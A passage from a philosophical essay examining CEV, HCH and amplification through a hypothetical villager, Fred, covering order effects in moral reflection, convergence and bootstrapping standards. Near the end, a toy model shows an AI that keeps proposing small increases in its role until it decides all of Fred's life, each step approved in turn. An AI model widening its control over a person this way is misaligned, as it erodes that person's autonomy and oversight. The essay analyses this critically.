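The drawback is that a designer could specify many different processes equally precisely. If Fred would form a different opinion of the road after a year with a teacher than after a year working at the hospital, specifying either year removes the indeterminacy, but neither is obviously the right one. The designer could use Fred's own views to choose between them, though that raises its own problems. The order in which Fred studies things can also change how he turns out, so the specification would have to include it. The designer therefore has to decide what was an open question about Fred, and may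 have no good reason to decide it either way.

### Acting only on what the candidates share

Another reply accepts that there are several candidates and uses only the wishes they share. All four Freds want their children to live, so it is true on both theories that Fred would want this. They disagree about the road, so the AI does not act on their wishes about it. CEV already applies this idea to disagreements between people, and it would be natural to extend it to the possible versions of one person. Where humanity's future depends on choices people have not made yet, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave the options open and wait.

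But he doesn't ask for unanimity. Coherence increases as more people agree, and as they hold their wishes with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy. A strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60%. If the AI weighed candidate Freds this way, a passionate Fred 4 could outweigh the other three. Giving strong preferences more weight seems reasonable when they belong to real people who will have to live with the result. But only one Fred will live beside the road, and it isn't clear why a hypothetical Fred's passion should count for more because he happened to learn about empty villages.

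Strict unanimity avoids the weighing, but the result depends on which Freds are included. If engineers include a Fred whose brain they rewired until he wanted to eat bricks, there may be nothing left that all the Freds want. They will exclude him, but they also need a rule for harder cases, such as a Fred who has lived for ten thousand years, and that rule will determine much of the result. Waiting for Fred to make up his mind about the road also does harm, because sick children have to cross the hunting ground on foot until he decides.

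### Tolerating some vagueness

Perhaps the argument requires too much precision. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose before he is bald, but some men clearly are. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* applies this to well-being, and would conclude that two lives are incomparable for a person if some of the most similar well-informed versions of that person recommend one life and some recommend the other. An account of sentience isn't necessarily flawed if it doesn't clearly settle whether insects are sentient, and an account of what someone wants may have similar gaps.

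On this view, the third premise is true of some questions and false of others, and so is the conclusion. CEV's output is determinate about baboons and paperclips, but indeterminate about the road until someone specifies the candidates more fully. This is the most plausible assessment of the argument for ordinary questions, but it is less reassuring for a very powerful AI, which might have to choose between the mirrored machines and the puppies. Joe's possible idealized selves may well agree that nobody should fill the universe with bricks and still disagree about which of the remaining futures is best. The more an AI can do, the more of its decisions will be ones on which the candidates disagree.

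### HCH under the same test

HCH also rests on a counterfactual about what Hugh would answer if he could consult a machine that imitates him consulting that same machine. The condition changes what Hugh can read, but not his character or abilities. A researcher can create a small version of it by giving Hugh, for example, two transit designs and three replies about them, then asking what he thinks. Friends could even stand in for the copies of Hugh one or two levels down.

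On both Lewis's and Stalnaker's theories, if Hugh reads the replies and chooses design A, it is true that he would choose A if he read them. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it sounds odd to conclude, from one flip that came up heads, that the coin would have landed heads if flipped. Hugh might likewise have chosen design B if he had read the replies before lunch. A definition of HCH therefore has to fix his state at the start, or accept several possible answers, each with a probability. Unlike the odds on the four Freds, we can test these probabilities, at least roughly, by asking Hugh similar questions on different days.

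Other details of HCH need filling in. Rafael Harth, commenting on Christiano's post about it, points out that HCH is a family of procedures that differ in who the human is and how long each copy has to think. Time must also stop for each copy while the copies below finish their work. Another reader, Richard Kennaway, asked whether a copy knows that he is a copy. If he does, the conditional fallacy can return, because a copy who expects to exist for only a day may think very differently from Hugh about how Hugh should spend the next ten years. Railton's remedy of having the copy say what he wants for the actual Hugh works here too.

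The endless chain of copies is a more serious problem, because it leaves HCH without a unique definition. Kennaway suggested that Hugh should consult the machine only about questions "smaller" than the one he received, in a sense that guarantees the chain will end. Suppose sizes are whole numbers starting at zero. Hugh must then answer questions of size zero without the machine, so those answers depend only on him. His answers to questions of size one depend only on him and the size-zero answers, and so on for larger questions. If Hugh's state is also fixed, every question has exactly one answer.

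This works well for a proof that splits into shorter proofs, but moral questions have no definite size. "Should a low-paid rider's hour count for less?" looks small, but Hugh may want to ask what fairness is before he answers, and a copy who gets that question may want to ask about particular cases such as low-paid riders. Another reader, Vaniver, suggested passing along a record of how each question arose, so that a copy can notice when the questions are circular. The copy still has to decide how to respond to the circularity, and his decision becomes part of the answer.

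The versions that engineers could build avoid the endless chain because any finite number of training rounds produces a definite model with definite answers. But these answers include the model's mistakes, and Christiano warns that they are not the same as a prediction of HCH's output.

Even when the chain ends, most of the tree can't be tested. In the ten-level tree that Christiano discussed, about a billion people work at the bottom. Suppose one bottom-level question in a million, or about a thousand in total, is so strange that it leads Hugh to a badly wrong answer. A researcher who gave the real Hugh a thousand bottom-level questions chosen at random would have a 99.9% chance of missing all the strange ones. To choose the questions, the researcher would also need to know what the copies higher up had asked, which would require running the tree or trusting a model's prediction of it.

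## Whether the order of reflection changes the result

A designer specifying how Fred reflects has to put the steps in some order. The order matters only if it changes the views he reaches, and it matters a great deal if it changes whether he wants the road.

### Changes that do not commute

Two changes to a person *commute* if the person ends up in the same state whichever comes first. Reflection is *path-dependent* if the same starting point can lead to different end points, depending on the choice or order of steps.

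Suppose Fred gives a weight, w, between 0 and 1 to keeping the hunting ground undisturbed, and opposes the road if w is above 0.5. He starts at 0.4. A year with the village elders (A) moves the weight halfway to 1, and a year helping at the hospital (B) halves it:

A(w) = (w + 1)/2

B(w) = w/2

| Order | Start | After one year | After two years | Fred's view of the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elders, then hospital | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.35 | Wants it |
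| Hospital, then elders | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Opposes it |

Both Freds have had the same two experiences. With these numbers, the second year determines the outcome from any starting weight between 0 and 1, because ending with the hospital year always leaves Fred's weight below 0.5 and ending with the year with the elders always leaves it above. The final weights in the two orders differ by 0.25, but that gap need not affect what he wants. If Fred opposed the road only at weights above 0.8, he would accept it in either order.

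More reflection of the same kind doesn't settle the question. If Fred keeps alternating, his weight approaches a steady swing, reaching about 2/3 after each year with the elders and 1/3 after each year at the hospital, so his view depends on when somebody stops the process. Shorter visits reduce the swing. If each visit moved the weight only 1% of the way, it would swing between about 0.498 and 0.503, but his view would still change every time because those values are on either side of the threshold.

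Other changes have the same result in either order. Suppose Fred thinks the odds that the game will return are 2 to 3, and he hears two independent reports, one of which triples the odds while the other halves them. He ends at even odds whichever he hears first. The years with the elders and at the hospital are different because how much each changes his views depends on the views he already has. Learning facts should therefore be the part of idealization least sensitive to order, as long as an early fact doesn't change how Fred interprets a later one.

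### The order of CEV's clauses

The definition of CEV lists its idealizing clauses without saying which the AI should apply first. Fred's hatred of Steve shows why this could matter. Suppose that, contrary to Yudkowsky's version, Fred's wish to be free of hatred depends on his belief in celestial beings:

- If the AI first removes the traits Fred wants to lose, his hatred goes. He then learns the truth about celestial beings, but by now he has no reason to want the hatred back.
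- If the AI first corrects his beliefs, he stops wishing to lose his hatred. When the AI reaches the clause about the people we wished we were, it finds no such wish to act on, and Fred still wants Steve dead.

The second order can be defended, since a wish that rests on a false belief seems a poor guide to changing anyone. In many situations that order would protect Fred from foolish changes to himself, but here it leaves him a would-be killer. A designer who prefers the first order because it saves Steve is using their own view of murder to choose how to extrapolate Fred's.

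Yudkowsky does settle one part of the order. Under the clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", the AI asks whether Fred wants a desire to count toward his volition before it asks what kind of AI an extrapolated Fred would want. If Fred still believes in celestial beings when the AI asks whether his hatred should count, he will exclude it. A better-informed Fred might include it, and the clause doesn't specify which Fred should answer.

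Accidents can also send a person down different paths. Yudkowsky describes the hunter-gatherer Freds who learn to design an AI as different "Everett branches" of one man. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, these are alternative histories that split off from the same moment. He concedes that the Freds would not write identical code and would probably write different AIs. Even two programmers with the same goal rarely write the same program, so different code is unsurprising, but the difference between the AIs is more serious if they would do different things with the world.

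The branching Freds start with the same mind and take the same course. They differ only in chance events, such as which question Fred asks when he is tired. If events this small can change which AI he builds, rearranging whole years of his education could presumably change it too.

### Order effects in moral judgment

Psychologists study the effect of order by varying the sequence of a few questions, since they can't watch a person reflect for years along two paths. Much of this work uses a pair of imaginary emergencies. In Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a person into the boxcar's path. Most people accept diverting the boxcar but reject pushing the person.

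Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*) gave cases like these to professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics. Testing philosophers was important because defenders of philosophical intuition had objected that earlier experiments used almost only untrained people, as Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* explains. When Switch came first, 54% of the philosophers rated the two acts as equally good or bad, compared with 73% when Push came first. The other groups shifted by similar amounts. People who had just condemned pushing tended to condemn flipping the switch as well, while people who had accepted flipping the switch still condemned pushing.

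The order also seemed to affect philosophers' principles. The Doctrine of Double Effect holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good outcome than as a foreseen side effect, and it is the standard explanation of why pushing is worse. All the philosophers had read the same cases by the time they were asked about the doctrine. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of those who saw Switch first endorsed it, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. Among those who saw two pairs of cases, both in an order that favored drawing distinctions, 70% endorsed it, compared with 28% of those who saw both pairs in the opposite order.

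For a second study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each person rated Switch and one other case on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The other case was either Push or Drop, in which a lever drops someone into the boxcar's path. Half the participants received instructions to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before they could answer. These are the shares who gave both cases the same rating:

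| Participants and cases | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who saw Push | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone who saw Drop | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors specializing in ethics, either case | 26% | 56% |
| Other philosophers, either case | 42% | 52% |

The larger shift among ethics professors may be due to chance. But neither expertise of any kind nor having held a stable opinion before the study made the order effect smaller. The instructions to reflect roughly doubled the time people spent. They also made people less likely to rate the cases alike (39% did, compared with 54% of those not told to reflect), but they did not reduce the influence of order.

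The result about principles did not hold up as well. This time 59% of philosophers endorsed Double Effect after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second, not a detectable difference. Only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to those of the first study, too few for a proper comparison. The *choice* of cases did affect views on another principle. 32% of philosophers who had seen Drop said that harming someone in a personal, face-to-face way was morally better than harming them impersonally, compared with 22% of those who had seen Push. So there is good evidence that order changes judgments about cases, but it is less clear that it changes the general principles a person would carry into later reflection.

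These effects were also measured over only a few minutes of thought, a poor substitute for the years that CEV might extrapolate, and the participants didn't get a chance to correct for the order once they knew about it. When a reader of Schwitzgebel's post asked what would happen if they did, Schwitzgebel said he didn't know. He thought the information might well reduce the order effect, but it could also strengthen the effect by making people try harder to be consistent. Even if the answers became stable, he thought they might still be wrong.

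Another reader, the philosopher Mike Otsuka, suggested that order could have shaped decades of professional debate. He quoted his own 2008 article about "looping" cases, in which the side track leads back toward the five people and only the body of the one person stops the boxcar. Moral philosophers widely judge it permissible to turn the boxcar in such cases, but they first encountered these cases alongside the ordinary Switch case. Otsuka showed students a case like Push first, and then a looping version of it. Most who gave an opinion judged it wrong to kill the one person in both. This was a show of hands in a lecture, and the version he used was new, so it doesn't establish that the professional debate would have gone differently. Schwitzgebel replied that he and Cushman had taken a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem and found no strong relationship between the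 order in which a paper presents its cases and its author's final view.

### Several equilibria from one starting point

The experiments fit a simple model of how someone reaches reflective equilibrium. Suppose a person begins with three commitments:

1. Flipping the switch is permissible.
2. Pushing the person is wrong.
3. If the numbers of people killed and saved are the same, it makes no moral difference how the killing happens.

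Any two of these commitments are consistent, but all three together are contradictory. Suppose the person starts with two, works out what they imply, and gives up the third. Someone who starts with the second and third will conclude that flipping the switch is wrong. Someone who starts with the first and second will conclude that it matters how the killing happens, and may adopt Double Effect to explain why. Someone who starts with the first and third will conclude that pushing is permissible.

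Each of these three people has principles and judgments that fit together, and none need feel inclined to revise them further. Goodman's advice to amend a rule or reject an inference, depending on which we are less willing to give up, doesn't prevent this, because the order of reflection seems to change what we are willing to give up. In the 2015 study, people rated Switch 3.2 on average, on the good side of neutral, when they saw it first, and 4.2, slightly on the bad side, when they saw it second.

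A person could avoid the problem by considering all three commitments at once and dropping whichever they hold least strongly. The order of discussion would then make no difference, provided the strengths were fixed beforehand. Considering further cases might also help, because one of the three commitments may have consequences that nobody is prepared to accept. This is a reason to expect order to matter less in long, wide-ranging reflection than in a questionnaire. But each new case also gives the person another choice about what to give up, so adding cases does not guarantee a single result.

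### What each method does with diverging paths

Under CEV, the AI acts where the extrapolations agree and otherwise leaves people's options open. For this to work, the AI must count differences between paths as *spread*, or unpredictability in the extrapolated wish. If designers fix one order in advance, the AI may predict Fred's final view with certainty and report no spread, even though the opposite order would have reversed that view. The AI therefore has to vary the order. It can't try every order, since even ten experiences can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, but it could try a large sample.

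In the road case, the AI would find possible Freds on both sides of the question and leave the decision to the actual Fred. But he will live through only one of the paths, and the AI's other actions may affect which one. If it arranges for him to train at the hospital next year instead of this year, it may change his decision about the road without acting on the road itself. To leave the choice to Fred, the AI has to consider indirect influence like this as well as direct influence.

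In amplification, the path of reflection depends on the human, H, and on how the question is divided into subquestions. Each copy of H answers a separate question without having seen the others, so every case is judged as if it came first, and order can still affect the result. In the 2015 study, people who saw Push first gave it an average of 5.5, while those who saw Switch first gave Switch 3.2, a gap of 2.3. Among people who rated both cases, the gap was about 2.0 when Switch came first and 1.3 when it came second. (The last figure is rough, because the ratings of Switch include people who saw Drop.) Asking separate copies would therefore favor the view that the two acts differ. That view may be correct, but the division of the question would have encouraged it before anyone offered an argument.

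Order matters again when H puts the replies together. In the version Christiano and colleagues tested, H asks subquestions one at a time, so an early reply can influence what H asks next. The model then learns from H's answer, which doesn't show that H might have reached a different one.

Designers could test whether order matters by running several branches in which H receives the replies in different orders or starts with different subquestions. If 30% of the possible orders would reverse an answer, ten randomly chosen runs have a 97% chance of including at least one reversal. This is practical for important questions, but each run takes more of H's time. A model trained to predict H could replace H in these runs, but it might be less sensitive to order than H. Someone would still have to decide what to do if, for example, seven answers favored design A and three favored design B. CEV has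 a rule for such a case, but amplification as Christiano and colleagues describe it would need H or the designers to supply one.

An AI carrying out CEV could examine thousands of paths of reflection, while amplification can examine only a few. But a real person can follow each step of the paths in amplification, whereas nobody could check most of the AI's predictions about where its paths lead.

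### Errors and free choices

If two paths of reflection differ in nothing relevant, it is plainly a mistake for them to lead to different conclusions. The 2015 study included an example in which a disease is expected to kill 800 people. One program saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the first problem of this kind described the results as people saved, and 79% did when it described the same results as deaths. Someone whose choice depends on the wording will probably agree that it shouldn't once this is pointed out.

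Even here, some people may read "200 people will be saved" as meaning *at least* 200, in which case the two descriptions are not equivalent. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second problem as on the first. Instead, answers to the second problem moved toward the answers that the first wording had encouraged. They leave open whether the pattern could be rational in some other way.

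The trolley cases are more disputed. Jeremy Pierce, commenting on Schwitzgebel's post, argued that moral theory should begin with judgments about particular cases, so a philosopher who adopts Double Effect to fit those judgments may be using the right method. Schwitzgebel replied that the principle could even be true, but he was concerned that the judgments behind it depended on a hidden influence that the philosopher would not endorse.

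This suggests that we can tell errors from free choices by telling people what moved them and asking whether they accept it as a reason. Fred would probably accept both of his years as good reasons, because the elders taught him what the land means and at the hospital he saw what happens to children who arrive too late. But he might not accept that the elders should count for more because he went to them second. That order looks like an accident that he would want to correct.

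To correct it, he would need to know how much each year *should* count, and there may be no answer. Isaiah Berlin argued that values such as liberty and equality are often incommensurable, meaning that no common measure exists for ranking them. *The Specification Trap* (2025) stresses that Berlin was making a claim about values themselves, not about human ignorance or irrationality. If he was right, some conflicts can't be resolved without sacrificing something important. In that case, it is a mistake to describe Fred's attachment to the hunting ground as a weight of 0.4, and there is no correct order of experiences for the AI to discover.

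More facts may not help either, because people can disagree about which facts matter, as *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) points out. The Fred who went to the hospital last and the Fred who went to the elders last can know the same things. One thinks first of the sick children and the other of the villages that emptied after their roads were built, and neither has to be making an error.

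If so, the divergence leaves room for a free choice, but only if Fred makes it. If an AI chooses his path of reflection, it also determines the outcome, even when both outcomes are reasonable. Nobody needs to reconcile a path that leads Fred to become a hunter with one that leads him to become a nurse, because either life would mainly be his own. But the road would cross land that the whole village uses, so the other villagers have a claim to be heard even if Fred's view contains no errors.

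### Whether longer reflection brings people together

Some researchers expect sufficiently good reflection to reach much the same result from many directions. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses this hope in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*. He writes that researchers often say it shouldn't matter who builds a powerful AI if they do the job correctly, because there should be a "path-independent attractor-well". An attractor is a state, or cycle of states, that a process approaches from many starting points. In a footnote, Soares guesses that running CEV on him alone would give almost the same result as running it on all of humanity, for instance because his extrapolated wish would be to consult everyone else's.

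A result can be independent of the starting point and still depend on the path. Fred's swing between 1/3 and 2/3 is an attractor too. If one Fred started at 0.9 and another at 0.1, and they alternated between the elders and the hospital in step, they would soon have nearly the same views. They would still disagree with a third Fred who was at the hospital whenever they were with the elders.

A critic in the discussion of Soares's post denied that human values have a single attractor. The critic compared extrapolation to extending a train line beyond its last shared station, where several routes are possible and none is neutral. This applies even to the same group of people, since designers could carry out CEV on them in many ways. The critic found this acceptable because some procedures are much better than others, and people may choose one by their own values as long as they don't present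 the choice as neutral.

A defender of Soares replied that most disagreements that survive reflection will be minor. The defender expected a lot of convergence on whether slavery is wrong and less on whether chocolate ice cream is better than vanilla, a kind of question individuals can settle for themselves. The defender didn't expect religious differences to be an obstacle, arguing that Catholicism is false and would not survive reflection. Other reasons for optimism were that human brains are very similar, people have already converged a good deal on morality, and those who still disagree can negotiate.

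Past moral agreement is weaker evidence for this than it looks. People in different countries who came to reject slavery shared a connected history, read some of the same arguments and influenced each other. Their agreement resembles that of two Freds who alternate in step. Showing that the path made no difference would require histories that developed separately, or at least evidence that people with little contact rejected slavery for similar reasons. The claim about Catholicism is weak because it assumes an answer to one of the questions that reflection is supposed to settle.

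Christiano's approach to indirect normativity lets reflection continue until he expects it to have converged adequately. An AI then needs only to predict what will happen as people reflect, without a theory of how their minds are organized. This approach would fail if people's views kept swinging as Fred's do, but real people may become less impressionable. If each round of visits affects Fred half as strongly as the last, so that each visit moves the weight halfway in the first round and a quarter of the way in the second, his view eventually settles. It settles at about 0.42 if he visits the elders first in each round, and at about 0.56 if he visits the hospital first. In either case, an observer would see a stable and considered opinion, and would not discover the other result by waiting longer.

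Christiano acknowledges that a human is not a single coherent entity, and that different ways of idealizing someone could strike different balances between their conflicting desires. He thinks this is easier to see in groups, where early steps can change who holds power.

On the other side, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, reject the idea that the people in a society share a hidden objective. They object that CEV seems to attribute all moral disagreement to misunderstanding, too little time to think, or impulses that our best selves would reject. In their view, societies have deep disagreements that nobody can argue away, and hold together through ways of managing conflict, such as laws, courts and legislatures.

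In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues oppose the assumption that ideal reasoners would agree, which they call the "Axiom of Rational Convergence". They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry, and suggest that AI safety could likewise do without it. They also cite research on disagreements that persist despite more education, information and time to think. But even a great deal of education changes a person very little by the standards of CEV. Both this research and the history of slavery are evidence about short paths of reflection, and neither shows where much longer ones lead.

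The axiom is also stronger than CEV needs. An AI following CEV is supposed to stop when extrapolated wishes are too chaotic, so if they don't converge and the AI detects the disagreement, it would be useless rather than dangerous. The objection is stronger against a designer who relies on one path and assumes that the others would have led to the same result.

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, propose AI that actively supports human flourishing without assuming that everyone will agree on what flourishing is. They picture several good patterns of AI behavior, each suited to a different context, including one in which people direct their own development. Individuals and communities would decide what they want the AI to help them pursue. The paper is not entirely independent support for Leibo and colleagues, because Krier also worked on their 2025 essay and both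 papers recommend the same four design principles. It also reports that, in surveys across several countries, social connection matters widely to people's flourishing, but the trade-offs people face vary with their circumstances.

A decision left to a community can still depend on the order in which people hear the arguments. A village that hears from the hospital's doctors the week before it votes may choose differently from one that hears from its elders. But actual deliberation lets the villagers notice this, call another meeting, and hear both sides again. They can also compromise, as the defender of Soares suggested. If a longer road around the hunting ground would still bring sick children to the hospital in time, the Fred at 0.35 and the Fred at 0.6 might both accept it, and the village wouldn't have to decide which of them had reflected in the right order.

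## Starting from people's current standards for changing their minds

Suppose villagers call a second meeting because they heard only one side at the first. They are applying a standard they already hold, that a decision is better when people have heard both sides. The bootstrapping problem is that any method for improving values needs a standard for what counts as an improvement, and the only standards available at the start are the ones people hold now, including any that are mistaken.

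Suppose Fred changes his mind about how to live only when the elders approve, and an AI predicts that he would decide better if he also listened to doctors. If the AI asks Fred, he will ask the elders, and they may say no. If it models a Fred who trusts doctors and acts on that Fred's wishes, it has replaced his standard with its own. It could also support the change with something Fred already believes, such as that people who have seen many illnesses know more about them. But then it is using one of Fred's standards to overrule another, and it needs a reason to give the first priority.

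People who start from imperfect standards may still be able to improve them, much as toolmakers have for centuries used crude tools to make more accurate ones. But toolmakers could see whether each new tool worked, because a badly cut gear jams. If Fred adopted worse values, he would judge the results by those values, so he might not notice anything wrong.

### A first procedure that can replace itself

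Yudkowsky's answer is to build a starting procedure that is good enough to find a better one. He calls it the *initial dynamic*, a "dynamic" being a process that takes knowledge about people and works out what they would want. CEV is his proposal for this role. In outline:

1. Programmers write a first definition of volition and improve it, over years if necessary.
2. The AI uses this definition to work out which procedure people would want in its place.
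3. If the extrapolated people agree strongly enough on a replacement, the AI adopts it and can ask the question again.
4. The revisions end when the current procedure is self-ratifying, meaning that its own output approves of it, or when people would want the AI to shut down.

Yudkowsky would like to ask for any "piece of code that humanity wants to run" as the replacement. It might be a legislative procedure or a constitution, and it need not extrapolate anyone's wishes.

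The programmers therefore don't have to get everything right the first time. But Yudkowsky writes that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum", so the first procedure has to be precise enough for engineers to build and good enough to answer extremely complex questions. He compares the task to building an AI smart enough to improve its own code. The comparison is only partly encouraging. Programmers can time code to see whether it runs faster, but the AI has to use the old definition of volition to judge the new one. If the old definition gave no weight to children's wishes, for example, adults alone would decide whether to correct this.

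So that such mistakes can be corrected, Yudkowsky wants the initial dynamic to leave out anything that would be hard to undo. This is why he extrapolates humanity as a whole instead of giving each person their own extrapolated wish. An AI that served individuals separately would need fixed rules about who counts as an individual and how far people may affect one another, and no set of separate wishes could change those rules later. A collective procedure can still result in individuals having control of their own lives. He avoids a built-in requirement to compromise for the same reason, since people who wanted to abolish it would first have to compromise about abolishing it.

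If people can easily revise a procedure, they can also easily make it worse. Yudkowsky concedes that if 80% of people turned out to be selfish, they might rewrite the procedure to exclude the other 20%. The excluded people could not vote themselves back in, so the initial dynamic permits at least one of the irreversible steps he wants to avoid. The starting membership is not neutral either, because he would begin with the humans alive today and let them decide whether chimpanzees should count in the next round, without giving chimpanzees a say.

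Yudkowsky also admits that different satisfactory starting points may lead to different "self-consistent attractors", end points that each count as best by their own criterion, though they might all lead to much the same result. An AI could survey the possible starting and end points and predict what wiser philosophers would think of them. If several remained, he would accept any that gave people a good place to live. This is sensible if all the remaining end points are good, but someone has to judge whether they are by a standard from outside the procedures, and today that means using a present standard.

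One of Yudkowsky's thought experiments suggests how to choose a starting point without simply favoring one's own opinions. He imagines programmers from al-Qaeda, brilliant, cautious and afraid of ruining the future of Islam, who consider what advice they would give an equally cautious American atheist building a superintelligence. Telling him to implement the Qur'an would be useless because he would ignore them. Yudkowsky thinks they would instead tell him not to trust his present self, and to extrapolate a wiser version of himself together with the rest of the world. Yudkowsky follows this advice himself because he would give them the same advice.

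The exercise rules out principles that appeal only to the person proposing them. But it works only for people who already believe that they could be badly wrong and that good advice should apply to their opponents too. A programmer certain that scripture had settled everything would have no reason to take part. Yudkowsky sets aside projects without this kind of caution, and says he doesn't know whether the rest would agree.

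### Three sources for a standard

The philosopher who imagined galaxy Joe considers three ways to choose how to idealize a person, and finds problems with all of them.

A designer would struggle to find a procedure that is right for everyone, whatever they think of it. The most attractive candidate is to give people full information, which prevents some mistakes, such as drinking petrol in the belief that it is gin. But Fred's desire to kill Steve and his wish to be free of hatred could both survive full information. To resolve the conflict, the designer has to add something else, perhaps a calm mood, a vivid imagination, or a vote among representatives of Fred's different sides. These additions are hard to justify as neutral. A calm mood, for example, improves accuracy only if there is already a correct answer, so preferring the calm Fred is itself a value judgment.

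A participant in the discussion of Soares's post made a similar point by comparing morality with chess. Someone unsure about a rule of chess can settle the matter by looking it up, but someone unsure whether they care about the suffering of fish can learn a great deal about fish and remain unsure.

The designer could instead rely on the standards the person already has. CEV does some of this when it takes into account people's wishes about what kind of person to be. But these standards can conflict as much as any other wishes. If Fred trusts the elders on some days and his own conscience on others, it doesn't help to tell him to use whichever method he considers best, just as it doesn't help to tell people who disagree about which voting method to use that they should use the best one.

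Relying on actual standards also gives some of a person's attitudes great power over the rest. Fred's wish not to hate and his wish for Steve's death are both wishes, and the philosopher asks why one should win merely because it is about other wishes. If Fred's standards determine the procedure, it can correct everything except those standards, which makes them infallible. People don't ordinarily treat their standards as infallible. Someone might endorse a method of moral reasoning, discover that it would lead her to stop caring about her friends, and conclude that the method must be flawed.

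This suggests using the standards that Fred would have if he were wiser. But "wiser" needs a definition, and taking it from the wiser Fred would be circular. A designer could settle for a self-ratifying procedure, meaning that the Fred it produces approves of how he came about, but this is too easy to achieve. If someone brainwashed Fred into caring only about paperclips, he would be grateful not to have wasted his life on things that now seem worthless to him.

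Yudkowsky sees a related danger in consulting an extrapolated volition about moral questions. If people always asked their volitions instead of inventing their own philosophies, the answer might one day be that they knew no other method. He therefore wants an AI following CEV to help people without arguing with them or showing them its internal reasoning. This preserves people's independence but makes it harder for them to notice when the AI has extrapolated badly.

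Adding more checks doesn't remove the problem. Suppose something counts as valuable for Fred only if ten copies of him would want it after a thousand years of thought, and another ten copies would approve each step after spending a thousand years on it. Stopping at ten copies or a thousand years seems arbitrary when there could be a hundred copies or a billion years. The checkers might make mistakes too, so they need checkers of their own. The philosopher pictures an endless army of copies who can never start, because each group must wait for its own supervisors.

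The regress is a problem, even though imaginary copies use no resources, because their verdict is supposed to *define* what is good for Fred, which makes any stopping point look arbitrary. It is much less troubling if Fred only wants advice about the road, because ten patient copies would probably advise him better than he could advise himself, even if a hundred would do better still.

The philosopher ends up treating idealized selves as advisers whom a person can follow or ignore. When a friend worried that his idealized self might be like the villain Voldemort, the philosopher answered that the friend could reject that self. This leaves the final choice with a real person, but it gives less guidance to an AI that has to act before the person has chosen.

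### Approving one small step at a time

In response to this argument, Christiano agreed that idealized judgment doesn't really work as a definition of what is good, but he considered it a useful heuristic. As in his 2012 design, people facing a catastrophe could defer to a version of themselves who isn't facing one, and they could often trust that version to decide how to improve further. To avoid accepting a procedure just because it ratifies itself, he suggested "baby steps each of which ratifies the next."

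This rule, *stepwise endorsement*, requires the person as he is just before each change to approve it. ARC's chain of delegates is a detailed version of the rule. Both block the simplest kind of brainwashing, because Fred judges each change before he undergoes it.

Another commenter gave the example of someone tired and cold with a hard philosophical problem to solve, who should first get warm and get some sleep. With more money and time, they might organize a conference and fly in experts. At each point they hand the problem to people better placed to think about it, who may hand it on again. The commenter could give no strong reason why this must work, but observed that people who think their opinions are already perfect tend not to come to the conferences.

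Christiano expects the simple version of the rule to stop being useful after a few steps have fixed the most obvious and urgent problems. People then face hard questions about which kinds of idealization are best, and eventually about the values themselves. He thinks even the apparently easy steps involve value judgments. Few people would object to a night's sleep before a difficult decision, but people might well disagree about whether losing the fear of death would make them wiser or just more reckless.

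There is also a problem with the rule itself, which a small model can illustrate. Let v be the share of Fred's life that an AI decides for him, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). At every stage, Fred accepts an increase of 0.05 over what he is used to. Today's Fred would reject anything above 0.2. After k steps,

v(k) = 0.05 × k

The AI might begin by choosing Fred's route to the hunting ground and go on to plan his meals. After four steps, v is 0.2, the most today's Fred would accept. But by then Fred is used to 0.2 and accepts 0.25, and after the next step he accepts 0.3. After twenty steps, v is 1, and the AI decides whom Fred marries and what he does all day. Fred approved of each step just before it was taken, yet today's Fred would have rejected the last sixteen results. Even if Fred approves of his next self, and that self approves of the one after, Fred may not approve of the last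 one, so endorsement isn't transitive.

Small steps don't always add up like this. If each step were equally likely to increase or reduce the AI's role, twenty of them would typically leave v about 0.22 from where it began. v reaches 1 only if something keeps the steps going in the same direction, such as an AI that only proposes to do more for Fred. Designers should therefore care about who proposes the steps as well as who approves them.

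The steady push could also come from good reasons. Suppose v instead measures how far a society has moved from accepting slavery, at 0, to treating it as a crime, at 1. Each generation accepts a slightly stronger case against slavery than its parents did, and the first generation would again have rejected sixteen of the twenty results. The numbers are the same, but most people today would say the first generation was wrong.

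### A veto for the first stage

One way to stop the drift is to require both the first stage and the immediately preceding stage to approve every result. The process then stops at 0.2. Fred keeps control of most of his life, but the society that accepts slavery also stops a fifth of the way to rejecting it.

Yudkowsky asks whether people in the past should have a veto over the future, and imagines the Americans of 1800 judging the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery was gone. Others might be horrified that federal law had decided for every state whether black people were people, instead of leaving the question to each state's white voters. He thinks interracial marriage would disgust even most abolitionists, and might make them wonder whether abolition had been a good idea. If each of the twenty steps in the model took a decade, starting in 1800, a veto at 0.2 would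 have halted moral change in 1840, a generation before the United States abolished slavery.

He concludes that something about humanity's future is guaranteed to horrify us, because things will get better. Expecting some shock is reasonable, but it is weak evidence about whether things have improved. A future in which an AI ran Fred's whole life would also horrify today's Fred, and he would be right. The effect of giving "the past" a veto also depends on which past people the designers include in the first stage, since the enslaved people of 1800 would hardly have vetoed abolition.

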